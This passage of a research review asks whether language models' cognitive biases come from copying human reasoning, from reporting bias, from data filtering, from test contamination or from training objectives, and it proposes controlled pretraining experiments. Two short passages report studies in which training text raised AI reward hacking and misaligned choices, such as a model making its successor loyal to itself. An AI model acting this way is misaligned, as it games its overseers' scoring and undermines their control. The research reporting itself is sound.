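The case for blaming next-token prediction is weaker for a bias that people do share. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of related events. The answers should obey rules such as this one:

P(rain) + P(cold but no rain) − P(rain or cold) = 0

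People's estimates break this rule in a regular way. When a sum has one more positive term than negative terms, as here, the result tends to be above zero. When it has two more, the result is about twice as far above zero. All four models showed the same pattern, though the larger models' sums were closer to zero. The models' answers to a repeated question also varied most for events with a probability near 50%, as people's do.

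One explanation for the human pattern is the Bayesian Sampler, a theory in which people imagine a few examples of an event and combine them with a prior centered on 50%. If someone imagines N examples and the prior has strength β, the average estimate of a true belief θ is:

estimate = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With eight examples and a prior strength of 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Someone whose underlying beliefs are 40% for rain, 20% for cold without rain and 60% for either would give estimates of 42%, 26% and 58%. The sum is then 42 + 26 − 58 = 10 percentage points instead of zero, although the underlying beliefs are consistent.

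Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that next-token prediction leads models to do something similar, because it can amount to combining a prior with the evidence in a prompt. Their experiment can't confirm this, because all four models were trained by next-token prediction on human text, which contains people's inconsistent estimates. Anything else that draws answers toward the middle of the scale would also produce a similar pattern. For example, a model that answered 50% to every question would get 50 points for the sum above. A stronger test would compare models trained on the same text with different objectives.

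Newer models don't simply reproduce human judgments about probability. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that people's judgments matched one another better than they matched even the combined answers of all the models tested. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), people and models pressed buttons to gather evidence and then drew a conclusion. The best reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people but were consistently worse at choosing which evidence to gather. Some models had the same weakness on the blicket task. Neither 2026 paper tested whether estimates of related probabilities are consistent with one another, so the pattern that Zhu and Griffiths found may or may not persist in newer models.

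### More than one sufficient cause

These experiments show that models can acquire some human-like patterns without copying people's reasoning. They don't show that chatbots acquired them that way, because a bias can have two causes, each sufficient on its own. A researcher who removed every biased passage from a corpus and saw no change might conclude that the passages had no effect, when either the passages or the architecture would have been enough to produce the bias.

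A bias can also require more than one cause at once. Primacy in free recall seems to be an example, since Salvatore and colleagues found it only when they combined a certain kind of task with a certain kind of network. So a bias may not come from the text or the architecture alone.

The evidence that biases can arise without learning from human reasoning is strongest for position effects and optimistic learning. For choices between gambles, the evidence concerns how a model represents numbers, not which gamble it chooses. None of the evidence covers the framing effect. A model trained on equations can't respond to the difference between "90% survival" and "10% mortality", because both descriptions lead to the same calculation.

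It also remains unclear whether models trained without human prose would develop the disjunctive bias. Kosoy and colleagues trained agents without any language on a version of the blicket task, rewarding them for identifying the blickets. The agents quickly learned to tell AND machines from OR machines, but did poorly on arrangements they had not met in training. The researchers report no general preference for OR. But the agents' main training included both kinds of machine, so the study could not show what a learner would expect after years of experience with ordinary switches and alarms.

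## Which text is written, kept and quoted

Human writing can also give a model a bias that the writers don't have. People leave out what their readers already know, and developers keep only some of what people write. The text they keep includes psychologists' descriptions of biases.

### What people leave out

In web text from around 2006, the word "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed". In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use the term "reporting bias" for such gaps between how often things are written about and how often they happen, and they found many examples in about a trillion words. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". "Won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Per mile traveled in the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times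 as often as airplanes, yet phrases for plane crashes appear more than twice as often as phrases for motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore mention a pencil's color if it is blue but not if it is yellow. The second is that people write about what they care about, so those reporting on a forest fire count the homes it destroyed and ignore the chipmunks.

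People write about murder more often than breathing, even though they know breathing is more common. Next-token training rewards a model for matching how often people mention things, not how often those things happen.

The same habits could distort what a model learns about causes. When two causes worked together, writers often leave one out because it is too ordinary to mention. In reporting a grass fire, they name the dropped cigarette but not the dry grass. Suppose that 60 of every 100 events people write about had one sufficient cause and 40 needed two causes together. If writers understand every case correctly but name both causes in only 10 of the 40, they will name a single cause in 90 of the 100 reports.

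A model that took these reports at face value would learn a prior of 10% for joint causes, while the writers' own prior would be 40%. Now give both of them evidence about a new machine that is three times as probable under an AND rule as under an OR rule:

- The writers' odds for AND go from 40/60 = 0.67 to 2, which is a probability of 67%.
- The model's odds go from 10/90 = 0.11 to 0.33, which is a probability of 25%.

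The writers reach the right answer and the model doesn't, although it has learned its corpus perfectly.

Reporting bias could just as easily produce the opposite bias. Suppose writers always name both causes of a joint-cause event, but report 10% of these events and only 2% of single-cause ones, because an unlucky combination makes a better story. If 600 of 1,000 events have a single cause and 400 have joint causes, as before, the corpus will contain 12 single-cause reports and 40 joint-cause ones, and the model will lean heavily toward AND. Predicting a disjunctive bias from reporting bias therefore requires counting how writers describe causes, which none of the blicket studies did.

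This account also leaves the resemblance to adults unexplained. Unlike the careful writers in this example, real adults make the OR error themselves. Adults may learn about causes partly from what other people tell them, and so hear the same trimmed explanations that models read. If so, models and adults would share a source of error, and neither would have copied the other.

### Whether models can recover what is missing

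Early language models made reporting bias worse. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared the real frequencies of human actions with scores from three models. The scores were further from the real frequencies than simple word counts, and made dying seem even more common than the counts did. When prompted for what happened after a man turned on a faucet, GPT-2 once produced "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere".

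Larger models did better on at least one kind of omission. People rarely state the color of something that has only one usual color, as *The World of an Octopus* (2021) confirmed, and in Google's collection of digitized books "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colors of 521 objects. Choosing the color that most often precedes the object's name in those books is right 36% of the time, and several small models did about as well. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 65% when the prompt included five examples, and 81% for objects with one typical color. As the models grew, their answers came to match people's judgments more closely than they matched the word counts.

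Scale has helped much less with image captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a huge collection of web images, describe where one object is relative to another. Captions also seldom mention what is absent or what happened before or after. Models trained on LAION scored close to chance on questions about position and time, and adding more data, more parameters or translated captions from other languages did not help. Asking people for the missing information did work. Of 100 captions written under ordinary instructions, 2 contained a negation, compared with 52 when people were asked to include one.

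The difference probably arises because a model can piece together the color of bananas from many other sentences, but a caption collection that almost never mentions position gives it little to work with. Causal rules could resemble either case. Gordon and Van Durme point out that text does convey obvious facts indirectly, for example when an expectation fails. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Likewise, "he dropped a match, but the grass was wet" implies that a fire needs both a flame and dry grass. A model that made good use of such sentences could learn how common joint causes are even if most reports omit one of the causes. The early models that Shwartz and Choi tested gained little from such sentences, partly because the models handled negation badly.

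### Whose text reaches the model

Douglas Lenat, who led the project to build Cyc, a database of common sense, recalled that the system once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it had information about from that time were. Shwartz and Choi saw something similar in language models, whose errors varied with the source of their training text. BERT, which learned partly from Wikipedia, with its many biographies of the dead, overestimated how often people die. RoBERTa learned from the web and overestimated how often people get murdered or arrested.

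Sources also differ in whose habits of thought they record. Almost half the world's population had no internet access in 2023, and English dominates the text that developers collect. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers OpenAI's GPT gave to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries with the necessary data).

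They found the same lean in a test of thinking style, where the task is to pick the two of three things that belong together. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person might pair hair with beard because both are the same kind of thing, or hair with shampoo because people wash hair with shampoo. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, where pairing by category is common.

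Atari and colleagues consider the training text the most likely cause, but they did not vary it. The preferences of human raters could also contribute, and so could the English prompts, which may lead a model to continue as an English-speaking writer would. Neither way of pairing words is an error, but the finding matters for cognitive biases that differ between cultures, as the tendency to explain behavior by personality appears to. A model could acquire the American version of such a bias and seem to match humans in general if a study compared it only with Americans. The disjunctive bias is probably not one of these, because Peruvian undergraduates showed it at least as strongly as American ones.

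Developers then filter the text they have collected. In one common method, they train a classifier to distinguish a set of good documents from ordinary web pages, score every page by how closely it resembles the good set, and keep the highest-scoring pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) shows that these classifiers can pick up features unrelated to quality, such as a document's length.

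A filter that doesn't select text by what it says about causes can still change what a model learns about them, even if no writer's reasoning has changed. The toy corpus from earlier mixed 75 casual posts (95% OR) with 25 engineering reports (35% OR), which made 80% OR overall. If a filter discards two-thirds of the posts and keeps every report, the OR share falls to 65%. If it keeps every post and discards 20 of the 25 reports, perhaps because they are long, the OR share rises to 91%.

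How much this happens in practice is unknown. No published experiment appears to link a particular filtering choice to a particular cognitive bias. The closest is the cross-tuning study by Itzhak and colleagues, but the pretrained models it compared differed in many ways besides their filters.

### Famous problems and their published answers

Training text also includes material about the tests that psychologists give people. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that the 21 models it covers could reproduce items from widely used questionnaires, apply the scoring, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

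One of the best-known reasoning problems describes Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the second option, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and textbooks that present the problem usually explain the correct answer.

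Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested whether models had learned the principle or just the problem. They changed details that don't affect the logic and gave each model both versions. A model that reasons well may still slip, but its slips should be as common in one version as in the other. If n₁ is the number of pairs it solved only in the original version and n₂ the number it solved only in the altered version, the test statistic is:

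z = (n₂ − n₁) / √(n₁ + n₂)

For example, a model that solved 60 pairs only in the original version and 30 only in the altered one would have a z of −3.2. Values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

In one experiment, the prompt began with the Linda problem and its solution, then posed a new problem of the same kind. All the models did worse when the researchers renamed Linda "Bob" in the example. Most also did worse on faulty syllogisms when phrases such as "a subset of" replaced the classic "all" and "some". Part of their apparent skill therefore depended on familiar wording. A model that passes a well-known test, as several did on the conjunction fallacy in the study by Bini and colleagues, may still show the bias on unpublished problems.

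Other changes revealed errors more like the human one. Models did better when the extra detail in the longer option was unrelated to the person's description, and when a generic name such as Lauren replaced Taylor Swift. People, too, commit the conjunction fallacy because the added detail fits what they know about the person.

Newer models still do better on familiar versions of a problem. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 50 textbook probability exercises and 20 counterintuitive ones. Average accuracy was 96% on the textbook exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84%. With one exception, the models solved famous paradoxes almost perfectly in their original form, but accuracy fell by over 20% on average when the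 researchers disguised the paradoxes.

One of the disguised problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host opens another door that hides no car. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. In the new version, the contestant wants one particular "golden" sheep, and the other doors hide an ordinary sheep and a car. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens a door with a sheep behind it, which turns out to be the ordinary one. There are three possibilities, equally likely at the start:

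- The contestant's door hides the golden sheep. The host had to reveal the ordinary sheep, so this case keeps its full probability of 1/3.
- The contestant's door hides the car. The host would have revealed the ordinary sheep only half the time, which leaves 1/6.
- The contestant's door hides the ordinary sheep. The host could not have revealed it, which leaves 0.

The first case is twice as probable as the second, so the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching.

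Most people who get the original problem wrong think that switching makes no difference. The models that failed here instead applied the published correction where it no longer holds. Avena and colleagues conclude more generally that models "have inherited flawed reasoning heuristics from their training data", but this example points to a different kind of inheritance, in which a model learns a correct answer and applies it too widely. Their experiment included no human participants and did not vary the training data. Accuracy may also have dropped partly because the disguised problems are harder to follow.

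### Acting out a known experiment

The psychology literature describes what participants typically do in an experiment, as well as the right answers. A model that recognizes the experiment could reproduce the typical result without having the bias in ordinary use.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested this by running classic experiments in four versions. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and it used either the textbook material or an invented equivalent. In the conformity experiment, for instance, the model judged which lines had the same length after several scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, alongside typical results for people. Figures are in percent or percentage points. For anchoring, 0 means the model ignored the irrelevant number and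 100 means it adopted that number.

| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 |
| Framing | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Anchoring | 49 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 101 |
| Sunk cost | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In some conforming answers, the model wrote the correct line length and then wrote that it would follow the group. The framing effect was larger with invented content, so the model was not just repeating the figures from the famous version. It may have learned the general result that framing experiments are expected to show.

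A simpler possibility is that the model treated the word "conformity" as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests giving an experiment the wrong name to separate these explanations, but has not yet done so. The pattern also did not hold for two Llama models, which hardly conformed at all, whether or not the experiment was named. The other three experiments in the table used only gpt-oss-120B, with a single scenario for each kind of framing content.

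The anchor, an irrelevant number in the prompt, did not affect the model's answer when the model could answer correctly without it. When the quantity was invented, the model's answer almost exactly matched the anchor. The anchor was then the only clue in the prompt, so using it may have been reasonable.

### Copying behavior reported in a prompt

In four studies, Yechiam and Tarabeih examined more directly how reports of human behavior affect a model's choices. The details of these studies affect what they can show about training.

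The first two studies used the invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. In the first, people had given up money to get the one they liked, for example by taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. Since the lottery was always worth 10, choosing a sure payment of 5 meant giving up half the value.

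When the sure payment was also 10, so that following people's taste cost nothing, in 37.5% of runs the models took it only if it was in the currency people liked. When the sure payment was 5, they did so in 17% of runs. The models thus still followed people's taste when doing so meant accepting a smaller payment, but less often.

In the second study, described earlier, people had merely taken the larger amount, but in every run GPT-4o's written answer treated their choice as a sign that they preferred that currency. A model might reasonably assume that people have some unstated reason for liking Tenits, but that can't justify the copying in this study, where the amounts explain the choice.

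The third study described to the models how people had responded to six coin-toss bets, each with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of $2 to $7. In one version, the participants were loss averse and mostly turned down bets with losses of $4 or more. In the other, they were gain seeking and mostly accepted losses of up to $6. The models then decided on the same bets. The table shows their loss aversion ratios, where 1 means gains and losses have equal weight. The last column shows the ratio, calculated the same way, for someone who always follows the majority of participants and accepts the one bet that split them evenly.

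| Participants described in the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 | Following the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| 43 loss-averse people | 1.22 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| 10,583 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 43 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Qwen followed the majority almost exactly. GPT-4o moved only part of the way and never became gain seeking.

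Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret the models' indifference to sample size as a sign of shallow copying, since the behavior of 43 people may be due to chance. That criticism applies to some bets more than others. The loss-averse participants rejected a bet with a possible loss of $5 by 60% to 40%, and 43 people with no preference would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. They rejected an even bet of $6 by 75% to 25%, which would happen by chance well under one time in a hundred. Even so, a careful reader would give the larger study more weight, which the models hardly did.

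The fourth study tested the two research abstracts described earlier, a third that put the human ratio at 1.31, and no abstract. For both models, the third abstract had an effect between those of the other two. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many bets after the abstract that reported almost no loss aversion as after the one that reported the most. Qwen accepted only 9% more, and its ratio fell from 1.17 to 1.05. So Qwen copied more than GPT-4o when given people's answers to the same bets, but much less when given only a summary of the research.

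The effect also depended on how the bets were presented. When GPT-4o decided on all six together instead of one at a time, the reported behavior affected its choices only where gain and loss were equal and copying therefore cost nothing.

### Why a prompt is not a stand-in for training

Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers on biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Their experiments show this for papers in a prompt, which affect a model differently from papers in its training data. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and theirs put a single report directly before the question with an instruction to use only that report. In training, a paper changes the weights slightly, as do billions of other passages, including many that explain how to evaluate a gamble. The paper will affect a later answer only if the model has learned to apply descriptions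 of people to its own choices and does so without a reminder.

The condition with no abstract suggests that this effect was weak in GPT-4o. Loss aversion is among the most widely discussed findings in behavioral economics, so the model's training data must have included many accounts of it. If those accounts had worked like the abstract in the prompt, GPT-4o should have been strongly loss averse even without the abstract. But its ratio was only 1.09, compared with 1.79 after the abstract that reported strong loss aversion. Post-training may have reduced a stronger tendency, or a plain question about coin tosses may not lead the model to draw on the research. The result is still evidence against the idea that training on accounts of a bias is enough for a model to acquire it.

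Experiments on a different kind of behavior, misalignment, show that descriptions in training text can affect how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models' behavior noticeably worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues. They trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored but gave no examples of it. The behavior became more or less common depending on the documents.

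In both cases, the documents were about AI systems, so the model could apply them to itself. A paper on loss aversion describes a bias in people, usually as a warning. Whether a model generalizes from such papers to its own choices is a separate question. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the psychology literature.

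## Experiments that could settle the question

Comparing finished models with people does not show where a bias came from, because several explanations predict the same answers. But the explanations predict different results when researchers change one part of training and keep the rest the same. The table gives these predictions for the disjunctive bias.

| Explanation | What should change the bias | What should not |
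|---|---|---|
| Copied human error | Correcting passages in which writers settle on OR against the evidence | Removing psychology papers |
| Accurate learning about the world | Changing how often the events in the text really have joint causes | Correcting writers' mistakes while keeping the share of OR conclusions the same |
| Training objective or architecture | Training a different network, or the same one with a different objective, on the same text | Changing how writers explain events |
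| Data selection | Adding back causes that writers leave out or pages that developers discard | Correcting the reasoning on the pages that developers keep |
| Text about biases | Removing psychology papers and popular accounts of them | Changing everyday explanations of events |
| Post-training | Using different instructions, raters or rewards on the same base model | Changing the pretraining text |

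More than one row can hold at once.

### Varying how often writers name joint causes

The most direct test is to train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in how writers explain ambiguous events. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora and rejected the idea as "costly and unrealistic". For the disjunctive bias, such an experiment could have four steps:

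1. Researchers write many short passages about fires, breakdowns and illnesses, in which the evidence fits either one cause or two causes acting together.
2. They make three versions. The writer settles on joint causes in 5% of the passages in the first version, 20% in the second and 50% in the third. The events, length and vocabulary stay the same.
3. They add each version to the same ordinary corpus, after filtering out as many of its own causal explanations as they can, and train several models on each mixture.
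4. They give every model the test with objects D, E and F, and record how probable it considers the answer that D is a blicket, which implies an AND rule.

Suppose the models take their prior from the passages and then apply Bayes' rule. Suppose also that the demonstrations with A, B and C are 10 times as probable under the rule they illustrate as under the other one. The probability of calling D a blicket would then be:

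| Joint causes in the passages | No demonstration | After OR training | After AND training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 2% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% | 91% |

If the bias comes only from the objective or the architecture, the three rows should be the same. They should also be the same if the bias comes only from text about biases, but then removing the psychology literature should weaken it. If post-training causes the bias, the base models should show no general lean toward OR, but all three groups should show one after identical post-training.

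A rise from the first row to the last would show that the text matters, but not that the model had copied an error, because the passages are ambiguous and neither conclusion is wrong.

A second comparison could test whether models copy writers' errors. Both corpora would contain 80 OR conclusions and 20 AND conclusions in every 100 passages, but this time the evidence in each passage would clearly favor one rule. Every conclusion in the careful corpus would fit the evidence. In the careless corpus, the evidence would favor OR in 50 passages and AND in 50, but the writers would wrongly conclude OR in 30 of the passages that favor AND.

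A model that learned only how often people conclude OR would behave the same after training on either corpus. If it learned how people get from evidence to conclusion, it would answer OR for about 60% of clear AND records (30 of 50) after the careless corpus, and AND after the careful one. This design avoids the problem of the two worlds that produce identical text, because the passages contain the evidence as well as the verdict.

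Data selection is harder to isolate by training models, because a text that omits a cause reads the same whether the writer overlooked the cause or thought it too obvious to mention. Researchers would have to study the writers. They could show people an event with two necessary causes, then ask some to describe it for a reader and ask others whether either cause alone would have been enough.

Researchers would also need to count how often web writers name joint causes. The experiment could show that a 5% share of joint causes produces a strong disjunctive bias, but this would not explain the bias in ordinary models if the share in ordinary text were 40%.

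### The closest experiments so far

No published study appears to have varied how pretraining text explains events and then measured a reasoning bias. Some of the closest experiments changed the data in a similar way but measured something else. Others measured a human-like pattern in models that never read prose. These include the experiments with Arithmetic-GPT, the small model trained on equations, and those by Salvatore and colleagues on memory for lists of words.

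Tice and colleagues came closest to the design above with their experiment on text about AI systems. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. Two of the corpora included extra documents, written by other language models, that made up about 1% of the text. The table shows how often each base model, given two actions, chose the misaligned one, such as making its successor loyal to itself. The extra documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

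| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, with documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Changing 1% of the text can thus have a large effect, so the causal experiment looks feasible. But the documents about misaligned AI in the third row made no difference in situations they didn't cover, and the effect of the causal passages might be just as narrow. If those passages were all about fires and breakdowns, a test about blickets would show whether models had learned something general, while a test about fires might not.

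After the same post-training, the model trained on the extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. An experiment that tested models only after post-training could therefore give the wrong direction for a pretraining effect.

### Why the number of training runs matters

The claim under test is about how a corpus affects models, and each training run provides only one example of that effect. Asking one model thousands of questions measures that model's bias very precisely, but it doesn't show how much the bias would vary between training runs. The cross-tuning study found that changing only the random seed can change a score.

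If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s points, and R models each answer n yes-or-no questions, the uncertainty of the average is at most about:

standard error = √(s²/R + 50²/(R × n))

With s = 5, testing one model on 10,000 questions gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Testing ten models on 1,000 questions each uses the same total number of questions but gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Adding questions reduces only the second term.

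*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* shows roughly how large s can be. It compared ten versions of Pythia 410M, a small open model, that differed only in their random seed. Overall scores on one stereotype test spanned 3.9 points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.4. Some of that spread may arise because a single category has fewer sentences than the full test.

The same study compared 25 models with a billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of text. Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the stereotype score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Each mixture was used for only one training run, so at least the smaller change could easily be due to the random seed.

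Tice and colleagues' error bars come from eight wordings of the prompt, so they do not include variation between runs. The drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be due to the random seed, but the rise from 45% to 51% is less certain.

Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, so ten runs on each of three corpora would take 600,000 hours with models of that size. Training time grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would take only about 500 hours. Thirty such runs would take about 15,000 hours, less than one of theirs.

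Another way to save money is to pretrain one model and vary only the last part of its training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them in the final 10% of training. Thirty versions that shared the first 90% would cost about as much as four full runs, but they would not count as thirty independent models because they would share any random effects from that 90%.

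### Telling a weak model from an unbiased one

Small models are cheap but may not understand the task. A model that answered at random would call D a blicket half the time after every kind of training, and could pass for one with no preference between OR and AND. A model that always answered "no" would look like an adult. The experiment therefore needs control questions with only one right answer:

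- Was the machine on when D and F were on it?
- A turned the machine on alone. Is A a blicket?
- A failed alone, C failed alone, and both together turned on the machine, which never malfunctions. Is A a blicket?
- Is F a blicket? (It is under either rule.)

A model could get the question about A and C wrong because of the bias under study, so researchers who discarded every model that failed it might discard the most biased ones. The question about whether the machine was on is a safer test of basic understanding, since it requires no inference about the rule.

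The scoring must also allow for a bias in the opposite direction. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* points out that studies do not always distinguish a model that moves against the human bias from one that doesn't move at all. A corpus with 50% joint causes might produce a model biased toward AND, so the test should include cases where the evidence favors OR.

Tests of very small models show why such controls matter. For *BabyReasoningBench*, Dhole (2026) adapted 19 tasks from developmental psychology into multiple-choice questions, 11 per task, with help from GPT-5.2. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 52% on average, and one trained on 100 million words scored 54%.

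On the blicket questions, the smaller model got 7 of 11 right and the larger one got 8. On the questions about learning causal structure, the smaller model got 9 right and the larger one got only 2. Ten of the questions in each task are variants of the first, so a model that consistently favors a certain kind of wording, for example, could get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. Such uneven scores are therefore weak evidence about how a model reasons about causes.

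The benchmark also can't detect a disjunctive bias. Its blicket questions test whether a model can work out causes from indirect evidence, and Dhole notes that they don't cover OR and AND inference.

### Speech to children and text by children

A model trained on the available "child language" would still learn mostly from adults, because most of that language is speech that adults address to children. Parents have the same prior as other adults, and they may simplify their explanations further by naming a single cause. If models inherit the disjunctive bias from adults, there is therefore no reason to expect a weaker bias in this model, and the bias might even be stronger.

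Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained small models on five collections of about 29 million words each. One was CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and caregivers, about 90% of which involve children aged 2 to 5. GPT-4 wrote another, TinyDialogues, which consists of conversations with children. The table shows results for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, averaged over three runs. The grammar score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The word score is the correlation with people's judgments of how similar words are in meaning.

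| Training text | Grammar | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 |

The BabyLM mixture combines child-directed speech with storybooks, Wikipedia and other sources. Dhole's two models were trained on this kind of text, although Dhole describes it in the abstract as child-directed speech.

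The causal experiment needs the approach that Feng and colleagues call "controlled rearing", which keeps the network fixed and changes only the text. In their study, the choice of text affected what the five models learned, but speech to children was not especially useful, and presenting the conversations in order of the children's ages made almost no difference. Neither test involves reasoning about causes, so the results don't show whether the models would differ in disjunctive bias.

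Text by children would be a better test of inheritance from adults, but 4-year-olds, who are best at inferring AND rules, can't yet write. Schoolchildren can, and more than half of the younger ones in the study by Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues still called D a blicket after AND training. Their schoolwork might show a weaker disjunctive bias than adult prose, if their written explanations match their answers in the experiment.

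The limited amount of text is another obstacle. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project to train models on old Polish texts, uses a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter to calculate that a million words are enough for about 100,000 parameters. By that rule, all of CHILDES would support a model with only about 3 million parameters. Feng and colleagues used a far larger network and showed it the same text 20 times.

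*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) makes a stronger case for small corpora. It proposes using BabyLM models to study, with little compute, how pretraining gives rise to bias. It finds that the BabyLM text is about as coherent as BERT's training text but much simpler, with an American fifth-grade reading level rather than an eighth-grade one. Simple text may be enough to pass on a stereotype, but an inference about D, E and F is harder for a model.

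Text by children also differs from adult text in vocabulary, length and subject. If a model trained on it showed less disjunctive bias, any of these differences might be the reason. Researchers could reduce these differences by asking children and adults to explain the same events, then having someone rewrite all the explanations in the same style without changing the stated causes.

### Why prompting a model to act like a child is a poor substitute

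Telling an existing model to answer like a 4-year-old would be much easier. Balog and Bakken (2026) tested this approach on reading comprehension in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*. They had almost 72,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, and told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would. They also told the models that the student might not always be right.

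The pupils in the main comparison group got 69% of the questions right. The models got 96% to 99% right, and the more capable models were the least like children. Random guessing matched the pupils' spread of scores more closely than any model did. Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap by limiting how many statements from the text the model could use to answer, rather than by asking it to role-play.

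On the blicket task, a model playing a child could mislead researchers in either direction. Children do better than adults when the rule is AND, but the model may make deliberate mistakes because people expect children to be wrong. Or it may recognize the experiment and give the answer that psychologists have reported for 4-year-olds. In both cases, the model would be drawing on what adults have written about children.

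Historical role-play has the same weakness. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that telling a current model to behave as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it learned about later events. A model trained only on old text has "no posterior knowledge to suppress" (*Wieszcz-XIX*).

### Text from before the psychology of bias

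Models trained only on old text can be used to test whether biases come from training on text about biases. Wason published the 2-4-6 experiment in 1960, prospect theory dates from 1979, and the first blicket experiments date from 2000. A model trained only on text from before 1960 can't be imitating the published results of any of this work.

The largest such model with a published description appears to be the 13-billion-parameter talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web text. According to its model card (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*), the twin learned from the same number of tokens and was built for controlled comparisons.

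Researchers could give both base models the lung cancer problem, with simpler wording if necessary. A framing effect in both would show that a model can acquire one without training on descriptions of framing experiments. Wording presumably influenced people long before psychologists measured its effect, so the old text could still carry the bias. An effect only in the twin would fit the explanation that models learn biases from the psychology literature, though other differences between the corpora might also be responsible. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

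The two corpora differ in more than their dates. The old text comes from scans, which contain errors. In Levine and colleagues' tests, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The old corpus consists of books, newspapers, patents and court cases, and includes nothing like a web forum. The twin did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halved the gap. Yakura and colleagues conclude that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

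Some modern text also got into the training data, so the model can produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The chat version is even less suitable, because Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it.

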